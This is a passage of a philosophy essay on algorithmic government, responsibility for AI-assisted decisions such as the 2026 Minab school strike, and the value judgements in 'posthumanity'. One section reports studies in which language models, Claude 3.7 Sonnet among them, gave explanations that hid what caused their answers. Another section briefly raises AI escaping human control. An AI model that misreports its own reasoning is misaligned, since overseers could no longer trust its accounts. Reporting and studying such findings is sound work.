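Danaher's second objection concerns technology that merely preserves a human mind in artificial form, for example by replacing the brain with a set of prosthetics. A person preserved this way might understand the government's algorithms no better than before. To understand them, everyone might have to connect their consciousness to the whole network of data that governs them. Danaher doubts that individual moral agents would survive this. The demand for participation rests on respect for such individuals, so integration might make the problem irrelevant without solving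 it.

This seems too quick, because people can share an understanding without sharing a will. Two neighbours could both understand the entire grid model and still disagree about whose field the power line should cross. They would still be separate people with separate interests, and Danaher's argument would still apply to them. But they would need a vote or some other fair way to settle the matter. At best, integration provides the understanding that his first premise requires, and people would still need institutions to take part in the decision.

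Even the understanding would be hard to trust. People who read an explanation can ask someone else to check it. If an implant gave the farmer a vivid sense that he understood the plan, he would need a way to tell real understanding from a feeling the supplier had engineered. Asking other people with the same implant might not help, because they could share the illusion.

Starting such a society also poses a problem. When a government proposed integration, everyone would still be an ordinary individual, with the usual claim to understand and take part in the decision. The government couldn't answer their objections by saying that they would understand once they had merged. Those who refused to merge might then live under decisions that only merged citizens could follow, which would make algocracy worse for them than before.

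Danaher thinks a combination might work. The law would restrict governments to algorithms that the best-informed people could understand, and enhancement or partnership would bring everyone else up to that level. This would require much less advanced technology than full integration, since nobody would have to think like a machine. It would also mean giving up better systems that no human can follow. Danaher expects the law to be easier to achieve than the enhancements, which he doubts will arrive in time.

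### Whether opacity matters in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher's argument oversimplifies, and that opacity can make a government illegitimate only by leading officials to violate the public's rights or fail in their own obligations. For example, if a ministry refuses someone a heating grant and can't say why, the applicant can't tell whether to appeal. An equally opaque system for choosing which street lamps to repair first may not violate anybody's rights.

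Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. The standards philosophers use to judge human governments would then apply less strongly to algorithms, and critics who consider algocracy illegitimate would need new grounds for that view.

If this is right, it helps pure algocracy more than joint steering. The minister still has a duty to give reasons, and she breaches it if she refuses the grant on a recommendation she can't explain. But it would be strange if a government could escape the duty by removing its last human official. Someone has to install the system, and that person hands the public's affairs to something that can't owe the public an explanation. That is a plausible reason to call pure algocracy illegitimate, even if the algorithm has no obligations.

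The ministry also can't answer Volkov or Danaher by pointing to good forecasts. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises research on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with other standards for judging power. A plan may be accurate, fair and popular even if the people who imposed it had no right to do so.

### AI that can explain itself

Danaher wrote about systems whose results often couldn't be explained even by their programmers. An AI system in 2026 can answer the farmer's questions in plain language for as long as he likes, which most ministries don't do. This seems to weaken the second premise, but the AI's explanation may not match what produced the decision.

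Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models' explanations reveal what caused their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they showed models sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint the researchers had put in a question, it acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may acknowledge such influences more often, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of what caused a decision.

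But officials rationalise too, and courts rarely try to reconstruct their actual reasoning. They ask whether the stated reasons are lawful and support the decision. The farmer can test the AI's stated reasons in the same way. If the AI's stated reason is that every other route would cost twice as much, he can hire an engineer to check the figures, and it may not matter much how the system first arrived at its choice.

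The real cause of a decision matters if the law forbids deciding on that basis. For example, a system that plans routes might avoid districts that vote for the governing party and then give a respectable reason for each route. Investigators can check for this more easily in an AI than in an official, because they can run the AI a thousand times, changing only the voting figures, and see whether the routes change.

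AI can therefore make government easier to understand if outsiders have enough access to test it. This answers only half of Danaher's second premise, because a farmer who understands the plan may still have no way to change it.

### The responsibility gap

Legitimacy also doesn't determine who must answer when a decision goes wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines nobody could. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it is defective. A machine that learns changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias reasoned as follows:

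1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it.
2. With some learning machines, neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control the behaviour well enough.
3. So nobody is responsible for what those machines do.

He thought society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and that they were too useful to give up.

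People can be to blame for harm they couldn't predict in detail if they could foresee that a machine would be unpredictable. Someone who releases a tiger in a town doesn't know whom it will bite but is still to blame for the bite. This reasoning applies to reckless uses of AI but not to careful ones. Suppose a ministry tests an AI system for running the power grid for five years, parliament approves it, and one winter it cuts off a hospital in a way that no test had suggested. The law can still make the ministry pay compensation, though there may be nobody to blame.

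Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues that Matthias's picture makes the machine too independent, because robots and AI act within collaborations that people start, supervise and can stop. A military robot is more like a soldier under orders than a lone agent, so its commander is responsible for what it does. Responsibility for a self-driving car lies largely with the company that monitors and updates it. Nyholm's reply works best where people can actually supervise the system. If the minister can no longer follow the system or manage without it, she is still called its supervisor but has much less of the control that would make it fair to blame her.

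Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) offers a different reply, that an organisation can be responsible for things none of its members chose. For example, two officials and an AI system might sit on a panel that decides whether to connect a wind farm. The panel connects the farm if a majority thinks the power line can take the load and a majority thinks the substation can.

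| | Can the line cope? | Can the substation cope? | Would connect the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | No | No |
| Second official | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel's decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel connects the farm, and the line overloads. Both officials can truthfully say that they would have refused. But the ministry set up the panel and chose its rule, and on List and Pettit's account the ministry itself can be responsible. It faced a morally significant choice, could get the evidence and form a judgement, and had control over the outcome.

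The result would have been the same if the AI member had been a third official with the same opinions. The ministry can also be responsible without anyone treating the AI as a moral agent. List does think AI might become one under certain conditions, much as a corporation can. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if someone has agreed to accept liability.

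Holding a group responsible can let individuals hide behind the organisation. Anyone who blames the ministry should therefore also ask who designed the panel, who knew its weaknesses and who failed to act.

People can still be held responsible for a joint decision when their contributions can't be separated from the AI's. Courts can already hold each of several parties liable for the whole of a harm they caused together. If nobody could work out which parts of an energy plan came from the minister and which from the AI, the ministry would still have chosen to make plans that way. The people who set up the arrangement therefore couldn't excuse themselves by saying that nobody was in charge of it.

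### What is known about the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ. KEYT reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. US officials have told several news organisations that the United States was involved, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

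The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall appeared between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website, but American records still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that some analysts had noticed the changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that one analyst's note went unseen partly because the relevant computer systems weren't connected.

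The US military planned its strikes on Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposed how to do it. Maven can also suggest targets, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Maven helped US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

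Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistaken strike on a school in Iran. In March, sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over many years. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have found the school. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described a longer chain of failures that included the outdated record, rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Both accounts can be true if people left the false entry in the database and a fast, software-driven process then used it to select the target.

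Staffing may have mattered too. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026).

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators counted reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Maven may still have correctly displayed what the database contained. Software can work as designed and lack a warning that a record is ten years old. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how the company's pitch had shifted towards protecting civilians by November.

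Claude's part in the strike is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no published account establishes whether the school was one of them. If Anthropic can't find out what Claude contributed to the strike, it will struggle to take responsibility for that contribution.

### "The system decided" and "a human made the final decision"

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the blame on AI in its headline, but its summary lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff alongside reliance on Maven. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. Saying the system decided leaves out the people who failed to correct the record, cut the staff and set the pace, all of whom could have acted differently. It also makes the fault look like a mysterious failure of machine judgement,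 when it has several ordinary remedies.

The military's own description is misleading in a different way. *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes a promise, apparently from Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It may be accurate, but it leaves out what the person who approved the Minab strike could see and how long they had to look.

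A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 people had each worked 24 hours over two days to check 1,000 targets, they would have had

20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes per target

With five people it would have been about seven minutes. The real numbers aren't public. Even 29 minutes might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who saw only the old record and a current photograph had little reason to suspect a mistake. A final human decision is a safeguard only if the person making it has information that could change the decision.

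### Who should answer for Minab?

Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't fit the reported facts well. People could know that old records become inaccurate, that notes get lost between unconnected databases and that fewer staff catch fewer errors without predicting how a learning machine would behave. The gap might apply to one part of the chain if Maven gave the site a high priority for reasons that no one can reconstruct. The Pentagon hasn't published whether it did.

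Nyholm's view would hold responsible the commanders who chose to use Maven at that speed. They could have ordered a fresh check of any target near civilian buildings, so they bear a good deal of the blame. But the record had been wrong for years, and it would be unfair to blame only those in command in February. An official told KEYT that the failures involved several layers and went back a long way.

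List and Pettit's account covers this better. If the reports are right, the Pentagon as a whole had the information that the site had become a school, but the people planning the strike did not. Organisations exist partly to pool what their members know, and the Pentagon had the means and the duty to do so. Palantir is a separate organisation with its own responsibility for what it built, and treating the military and its software as one entity would obscure that.

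*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". It disciplined sixteen people over the first and nobody over the second, and brought no criminal charges for either. People can evidently avoid answering for a strike without AI, though AI gives them something else to blame.

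Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. A proper accounting of the Minab strike would have to include what Maven displayed about the site, whether a language model had summarised any of the documents, who approved the strike and how long they had to decide. Danaher's standard of participation does little for the children's parents, who never had a say in American military decisions. But Volkov's point about obligations applies to them, because the Pentagon can owe them an explanation even if Maven can't.

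## The value judgements carried by the word "posthumanity"

Calling joint steering "posthumanity" can convey a value judgement while seeming only to describe, much as saying that "the system decided" to strike the school in Minab takes a side about blame. Writers have used the word, or ideas that usually come with it, to suggest that the change is progress, that nobody can stop it, that it makes no sense to ask who is in control, that humanity and AI are two partners, or that something precious has ended. The idea of something after the human does not by itself imply any of this, and Roden's neutral definition shows that a writer can use the idea without these judgements.

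### Is what comes after humans better?

The argument from progress runs as follows:

1. Posthumanity comes after the human stage.
2. Later stages improve on earlier ones.
3. So posthumanity improves on the human stage.

Few writers state the second premise outright, but transhumanists who speak of overcoming the human come close. Herbrechter thinks they have confused "trans", which means beyond and implies that something has been overcome, with "post", which means only after. Ordinary usage supports him, since calling an economy "post-war" doesn't imply that it is better than the one before the war.

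The second premise is more tempting when the subject is technology. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At one, Senator Cory Booker said that now is the best time to be alive "because of technology, innovation, and everything". He may well be right that technology has made life better so far, but life also got better because governments restricted leaded petrol and asbestos. Someone who believed that newer technology is always better would have had no reason to restrict them.

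Progress for some people can be a disaster for others. Leach retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which University of California researchers developed a machine that harvested tomatoes quickly and cheaply. The tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests, and many people dismissed the machine's opponents as "antitechnology" or "antiprogress". The machine did improve harvesting, but the workers were asking who should bear the losses, and calling the machine progress didn't answer that question.

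Joint steering could be progress in a limited sense. If an energy ministry and its AI write a plan that brings fewer blackouts and lower bills than the last one, that is a reason to keep using the AI for energy plans. It doesn't show that humanity has reached a higher stage of development, or that the same arrangement would improve the courts.

### Is resistance pointless?

Another argument starts from the claim that people are already inseparable from AI, or from computational media in general. Since nobody can resist what they can't be separated from, the argument goes, resisting further integration is pointless.

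Gardels and Hayles both assert the premise, but Hayles doesn't seem to accept the conclusion. She told Damiani that the growing interaction between technology and evolution presents "both enormous opportunities and existential risks", and she still asks where people want to go as a species, which assumes they have a choice.

Herbrechter admits that posthumanists have made the argument easier to put forward. Many of them stress that technology made humans human. He calls this "a bit of an own goal", because transhumanists can reply that a species which has always been technological has no reason to resist becoming more so. He proposes asking what problem each technology solves and what side effects it has, instead of talking about technology in general. This seems right, because people can depend on technology and still reject a particular one.

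The argument also conflates giving up existing uses of AI with refusing new ones. Practical inseparability makes past choices hard to undo but leaves most future ones open. For example, an energy ministry that has dismissed its modellers would find it hard to give up AI forecasts, but it would find it much easier to refuse a next step such as letting the AI issue permits by itself.

In the Senate hearings, speakers cited inevitability mainly as a reason not to legislate. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Booker used the same image. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for a pause.

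Leach finds a contradiction in the testimony of industry witnesses, who presented AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. The two claims could be reconciled by arguing that AI will arrive whatever the United States does, and that strict American laws would only hand the lead to another country. Dally did warn senators to protect the American lead. But this argument shows at most that one country would achieve little by acting alone, and it leaves open what several countries could do together.

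No pause followed, as Blumenthal had predicted, but this is weak evidence that a pause was impossible. As a senator, he was one of the people who decided whether Congress would act.

### Is it a mistake to ask who is in control?

Gardels remarks that the symbiosis of people and machines blurs who or what is in control. This could lead to the stronger claim that there is no longer any point in asking who or what is in control. The argument would be that nobody in a network can be in control, because agency is spread across the network and control requires a single controller.

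Control doesn't require a single controller, so it still makes sense to ask who has control when agency is distributed, though the answer is longer. Coalition governments have no single controller, yet political journalists can report what each party got. A party with five seats may have no influence over the budget but complete power to bring the government down. In any shared decision, one can ask what each participant could have changed and who could have stopped it. In the energy ministry, the minister can cancel the plan, the AI affects which three options she sees, and the supplier can alter the AI with an update, while the farmer whose field lies in the path of a power line can only write a letter.

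Hayles's position is compatible with this, since people can accept that human agency is not the only agency in a network and still ask how much of the agency is human and whose it is.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that technology firms have a commercial reason to describe their products as autonomous, and that this can draw scrutiny away from their own practices. Herbrechter thinks AI might one day develop a life of its own, but only because "certain people, corporations and institutions" want it to and are pushing it that way.

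### Who are "we"?

Neither humanity nor AI is a single party that could make an agreement. No institution acts for humanity as a whole, and AI systems belong to particular firms and states, which can change what the systems do. Yet "we are already posthuman" is a claim about everyone, and talk of humans and AI steering together makes them sound like two partners.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates and other communicators, reports that Americans tend to think of AI as standing in opposition to humankind. The institute says this makes it hard for them to see the people who design AI, apply it and interpret its results. Talk of partnership is friendlier, but it still presents AI and humankind as two separate parties, so it hides the same people.

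Herbrechter complains that the unelected leaders of a few giant technology companies "think they can decide where 'we' are going". The Senate hearings are a small example of how uneven this "we" can be. The first three, on rules for AI in general, had nine witnesses. According to Leach's list, five were technology company executives and four were professors, and none appeared on behalf of workers or consumers.

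Torres similarly asks who will own the computers on which digital minds exist, and whether poor people as well as billionaires will have the chance to merge with AI. Torres thinks poor people obviously won't, because the technology industry's rich already separate themselves from everyone else with gated communities and private bunkers.

This prediction is less secure than Torres suggests. People who live behind gates have sold phones and chatbots to billions of customers, and they could make money by selling the means to merge too. But the question of ownership would remain even if everyone could afford to merge. A firm that owned the computers could raise its prices, change its terms or close down, and an uploaded person who fell behind on the fees would have nowhere else to live.

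The word "human" once had the same fault. Hayles notes that liberal humanism celebrated self-ownership while slavery continued. Posthumanists could repeat the error with a newer word. Leach cites research on the poorly paid workers who moderate and test AI systems, and on data centres in drought-prone parts of Latin America. These workers and the people living near the data centres are as entangled with AI as anyone in Silicon Valley, but they have almost no say in it.

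Some posthumanists have seen the problem. Herbrechter cites an article by the philosopher Rosi Braidotti whose title says that "we" are in this together but are not one and the same. A simple precaution is to replace "we" with a list of those it covers. "We now plan energy together with AI" then becomes a claim about a minister, a software supplier, its shareholders, several million bill payers and a farmer, which makes it much easier to see which of them took part in the planning.

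### Has something precious ended?

People who dislike the prospect can use the same vocabulary to mourn. Torres describes uploaded minds as bodiless, with boundaries so porous that they would merge into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". Herbrechter, himself a posthumanist, says some posthumanism may amount to "dehumanisation". He suspects technology leaders would like to remove people from driving the planet as they have removed them from driving cars. He also writes that people give up a piece of themselves each time they accept that AI has matched them at something.

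The argument from loss has two premises: that people had something valuable, and that posthumanity ends it. Judging either premise requires knowing what the valuable thing was. If it was the wholly self-governing individual, Hayles would reply that nobody has ever been one, so there is nothing to lose. But people can suffer smaller losses whether or not they were ever fully autonomous. For example, a doctor can lose a skill, and a voter can lose influence over energy policy.

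Herbrechter's remark about giving up a piece of ourselves seems wrong as it stands. Chess players have long admitted that programs beat them, and they still play. But he connects the remark with a more serious charge, what Kant called self-inflicted immaturity, the failure to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. A minister gives up nothing by admitting that the AI predicts demand better than she does, but she does give something up if she stops forming a view about what the predictions are for. If the decisions still turned out well, this loss would matter only if human control has value in itself.

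Announcing the end of the human can also make a loss seem more final than it is. If the ministry let its modellers go in 2031, it could in principle hire and train others in 2033. Someone who describes the dismissals as part of the end of an era is less likely to propose hiring again.

### From dependence to authority

Several of these judgements rest on the idea that something people can't do without must already share authority over them. Hayles told Damiani that nonhuman cells in the body outnumber human cells by about ten to one. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) estimated that the numbers are roughly equal, but people depend on their bacteria either way. Cities depend just as heavily on power grids. Nobody thinks that bacteria or power grids should have a vote, so an AI would need more than people's dependence on it to justify a share of authority.

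An AI system's reliability is a reason to act on what it reports, within the range in which it has proved reliable, but does not by itself justify giving the system a share in steering the future. If a smoke alarm has never been wrong, people have an excellent reason to leave the building when it sounds, but no reason to give it a say in where they should live afterwards.

Understanding would add more, because if an AI understands how the grid works and why blackouts matter, the minister ought to listen to it and to have a reason if she rejects its advice. The same is true of a good engineer, but expertise in engineering doesn't give anyone a right to govern.

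An AI might also have interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. If so, it would be wrong to ignore how decisions affect it. But having interests would not by itself give it a claim to make those decisions, since dogs and infants have interests too, and adults decide for them.

Adult citizens who share authority usually have all of these things. They also live under the decisions they make, can bargain and keep agreements, and can answer to one another for their choices. Foreigners who have worked and paid taxes in a country for thirty years have all of these features too, yet most countries still exclude them from national elections. Many people think this is unjust, which suggests that these features create a claim that a political community then has to recognise.

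An AI with all these features would still face an obstacle that foreign residents don't. If a supplier can change its systems' goals with an update, giving those systems votes amounts to giving the supplier votes. The supplier could also run a thousand copies of one system, and it is hard to say whether the copies should get one vote or a thousand. An AI could share authority in its own right only if it were independent of its owner, and no government would be comfortable arranging that.

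Posthumanists such as Hayles reply that people who deny their dependence on other species feel entitled to exploit them, and that this has helped cause the ecological crisis. The point applies to people as well, since the idea that depending on others gives them no authority has a bad history. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, and husbands depended on the unpaid work of their wives, while the law gave neither the workers nor the wives a say.

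But these people had a claim because they had judgement and interests of their own and had to obey laws that others made. They would have had the same claim if nobody had needed them. Being needed gave them power rather than a claim, since workers can refuse to work for an owner who needs them. Such power can also go to those who have no right to it. If an energy ministry can't run without its AI, the supplier has this power because it can threaten to withdraw the service.

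Hayles is right that people should admit what they depend on. Doing so gives them a reason to take better care of bacteria and forests, and to train staff and keep a second supplier when they rely on an AI system that a company owns. It doesn't give them a reason to grant any of these a role in government.

### Other names for the arrangement

"Posthumanity" is one of several descriptions of a future steered jointly by humans and AI, and in an older one people and computers have clearly separate roles. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would cooperate in making decisions. He compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his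 "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs. Computers would take over that work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results.

Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he didn't claim that their partnership with humans would last. He guessed that it might go on for ten years or five hundred, and he expected those years to be the most intellectually creative in history.

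His division of labour no longer fits well, because AI now suggests hypotheses and ranks goals. The comparison with the fig and the wasp was never perfect either, because they both gain offspring, and it isn't clear that a computer gains anything from helping people think.

"Co-evolution" usefully leaves open whether the relationship is good for anyone, since parasites and hosts co-evolve too. But it makes AI sound like a wild species, although companies decide which systems to train and sell. "Human-AI co-governance" is the most political of these names. It raises useful questions about who holds which powers and who can appeal, but it also implies, without argument, that AI has a rightful share in government.

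The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* prefers "tool" to both "competitor" and "collaborator". It rejects Harari's claim that AI is an agent because AI can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The word "tool" reminds readers that somebody is using the AI, but it is less accurate once the system helps decide what the user wants.

| Description | What it presupposes | What it leaves out |
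|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis | Two different partners that both benefit | Who owns one of them |
| Co-evolution | Each side changes in response to the other | Who directs the changes |
| Co-governance | Both sides have a right to govern | Why AI has that right |
| Tool | People set the ends | How the system influences those ends |
| Posthumanity | A human stage has finished | What finished, when, and for whom |
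| Joint steering | Both sides' judgement affects the outcome | Which people take part, and by what right |

The term "joint steering" presupposes less than most of the other terms, but it is not neutral. It treats people as one side, so anyone who uses it has to ask separately which people are steering.

### Do descriptions change what people want?

No experiment seems to have tested how the words "posthuman", "symbiosis" or "co-governance" affect people's views on policy. The closest studies compare other ways of describing AI, and on the whole they suggest that people respond more to the claims in a text than to its vocabulary.

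In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". All answered questions before and after reading, about topics such as responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the value of safety testing.

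The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no meaningful effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, however, the results were inconclusive on loss of control and on AI's own responsibility, the measures most relevant to the argument about authorship.

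A further 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading can change some opinions. Even these articles didn't clearly change views about losing control.

Describing AI as a being with its own aims has a different effect. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion could switch itself on and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. People who read this version thought AI more harmful and more deserving of good treatment than people who read about a Corion without this freedom did, but they were no more likely to support bans on advanced AI. Describing Corion as able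 to feel raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the last. People may therefore react strongly to the idea of an AI partner without changing their minds about what governments should do.

Judgements of progress and loss seem to matter more. Before chatbots were common, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, compared a text that presented AI as "social progress" with one that presented it as a "Pandora's box". People who read the first text supported AI more, but the comparison doesn't show whether that text raised support or the other lowered it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact reduced Americans' support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies. Both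 studies varied the claims about AI's benefits and dangers as well as the words for it, so they are better evidence about the effect of arguments than of a name.

The closest test of how belief in inevitability affects people is a survey about timing. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that in March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the later ones. But all three groups read that the technology was coming, so the survey can't show how people respond when they believe they could prevent it. In Leach's hearings, senators who called AI unstoppable also doubted that a pause could happen, but the hearings don't show that the first belief caused the second.

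Some evidence suggests that people can learn to see the humans behind AI. The FrameWorks Institute found that explaining how people choose the data, build the systems and use the results made readers less likely to believe that AI works without humans. The survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, ended in March 2023 (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026), so the public may think differently now. The comparison group read nothing, which makes it harder to tell how much this particular explanation contributed.

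The institute's advice is not neutral, because plain descriptions can carry value judgements as easily as grand ones. The institute recommends telling people that AI has no awareness, partly because this calms fears that AI will take over. But a system could escape human control without being aware of anything, so a lack of awareness doesn't justify the reassurance.

Metaphors can influence opinions on other subjects. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who thought of crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation, while those who thought of it as a beast were more inclined to punish. That result is disputed. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no effect of the metaphor in a follow-up study.

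Researchers could test the effect of the word "posthumanity" directly with an inexpensive survey. They could describe the same energy ministry to three groups, calling the arrangement "posthuman government", "symbiosis" or "government with AI tools", and ask each group whether parliament should be able to switch the system off. Because the facts would be identical, any difference in the answers would come from the name.

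## Whether it matters that humans do the steering

Suppose a country's energy plan needs the consent of both parliament and an AI system. Parliament votes to keep three old coal plants open. The AI refuses because it predicts more deaths from air pollution than the members had assumed, and parliament reluctantly passes a plan without the plants. Ten years later everyone, including the former miners, agrees that this plan was better.

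Suppose also that parliament gave the AI its veto by a fair vote and that the system works reliably. These assumptions set aside the practical reasons for human control and the question of democratic legitimacy. If the country has still lost something, then it matters in itself that humans do the steering.

People can care about who decides as well as what happens. Citizens might accept that the air is cleaner and still think the arrangement is worse, because they would rather have made their own mistake. In the example, "better results" therefore has to mean better health, lower bills and greater reliability, which leaves open how much it matters who decides.

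### Survival, values and choice

In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should share power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In one essay, Carlsmith separates the worry that AI will kill everyone from the worry that AI's values will steer the future in place of human ones.

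Whether humans choose an outcome for themselves is a separate question from whether it reflects what they value. A waiter who has served a customer for years might bring her the dish she would have ordered. Her tastes determined the meal, but she didn't choose it. She may not mind this at dinner, but she would probably mind if someone picked her husband the same way.

| Future | Do humans survive? | Do human values shape it? | Do humans choose it? |
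|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people and covers the planet with factories | No | No | No |
| AI replaces people but carries on their art, science and friendships | No | Yes | No |
| A kind AI ruler gives people what they care about | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parliament and AI must both agree | Yes | Yes | Only where the AI agrees |
| Humans govern alone | Probably | Yes, often badly | Yes |

A successionist could welcome a future in which AI carries on human art and science without any humans. Most other people would not, which suggests they care about human survival as well as human values.

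In the coal example, the citizens are alive, and the AI may have based its refusal entirely on what they care about, which it learned from their letters and votes. Yet they couldn't do what their representatives had decided. Joint steering doesn't always have this effect. If parliament could overrule the AI, citizens would keep much more control over the choice, although the AI would still influence which options they considered.

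### Williams on siding with humans

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice" that being human can matter morally. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out the argument and defends it against Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, who think that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Williams's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

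1. The universe has no point of view, so things are important only to someone.
2. Human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, and "it's a human being" is one of our ordinary reasons for action.
3. Critics would replace this reason with features such as rationality or the capacity to suffer, but those features also matter only because they matter to someone.
4. So the critics' standard has no firmer foundation than loyalty to humans.

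Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would improve without our prejudices, or without us. He thought people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group may resist assimilation. In one version the aliens kill nobody but painlessly remove our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. That version is closest to the AI's veto, since people survive and the result is supposed to be better.

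Singer replies that people should reject the tribal instinct and side with whoever does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove humanity to prevent much greater misery and injustice, but he accepts that we should agree with the judge if that happened. Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and he thinks neither has the moral importance of consciousness or rationality. He adds that a racist could treat race as a basic reason just as Williams treats humanity.

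Williams admitted that the differences between loyalty to humans and racism don't prove that this loyalty isn't a prejudice. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university course notes, points out that people can criticise human privilege from a human point of view, which leaves the question of which group loyalties are acceptable. This weakens Williams's fourth step, because even if neither of two standards has a basis in the universe itself, one can still fit better with everything else people believe.

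Grau has a better answer to the charge that loyalty to humanity is arbitrary. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Few people would care, and he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau concludes instead that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry or genes. This seems right, but it makes loyalty to humanity a poor reason for excluding AI for ever. If silicon people belong because they share our way of life, an AI that came to share it fully enough might belong too.

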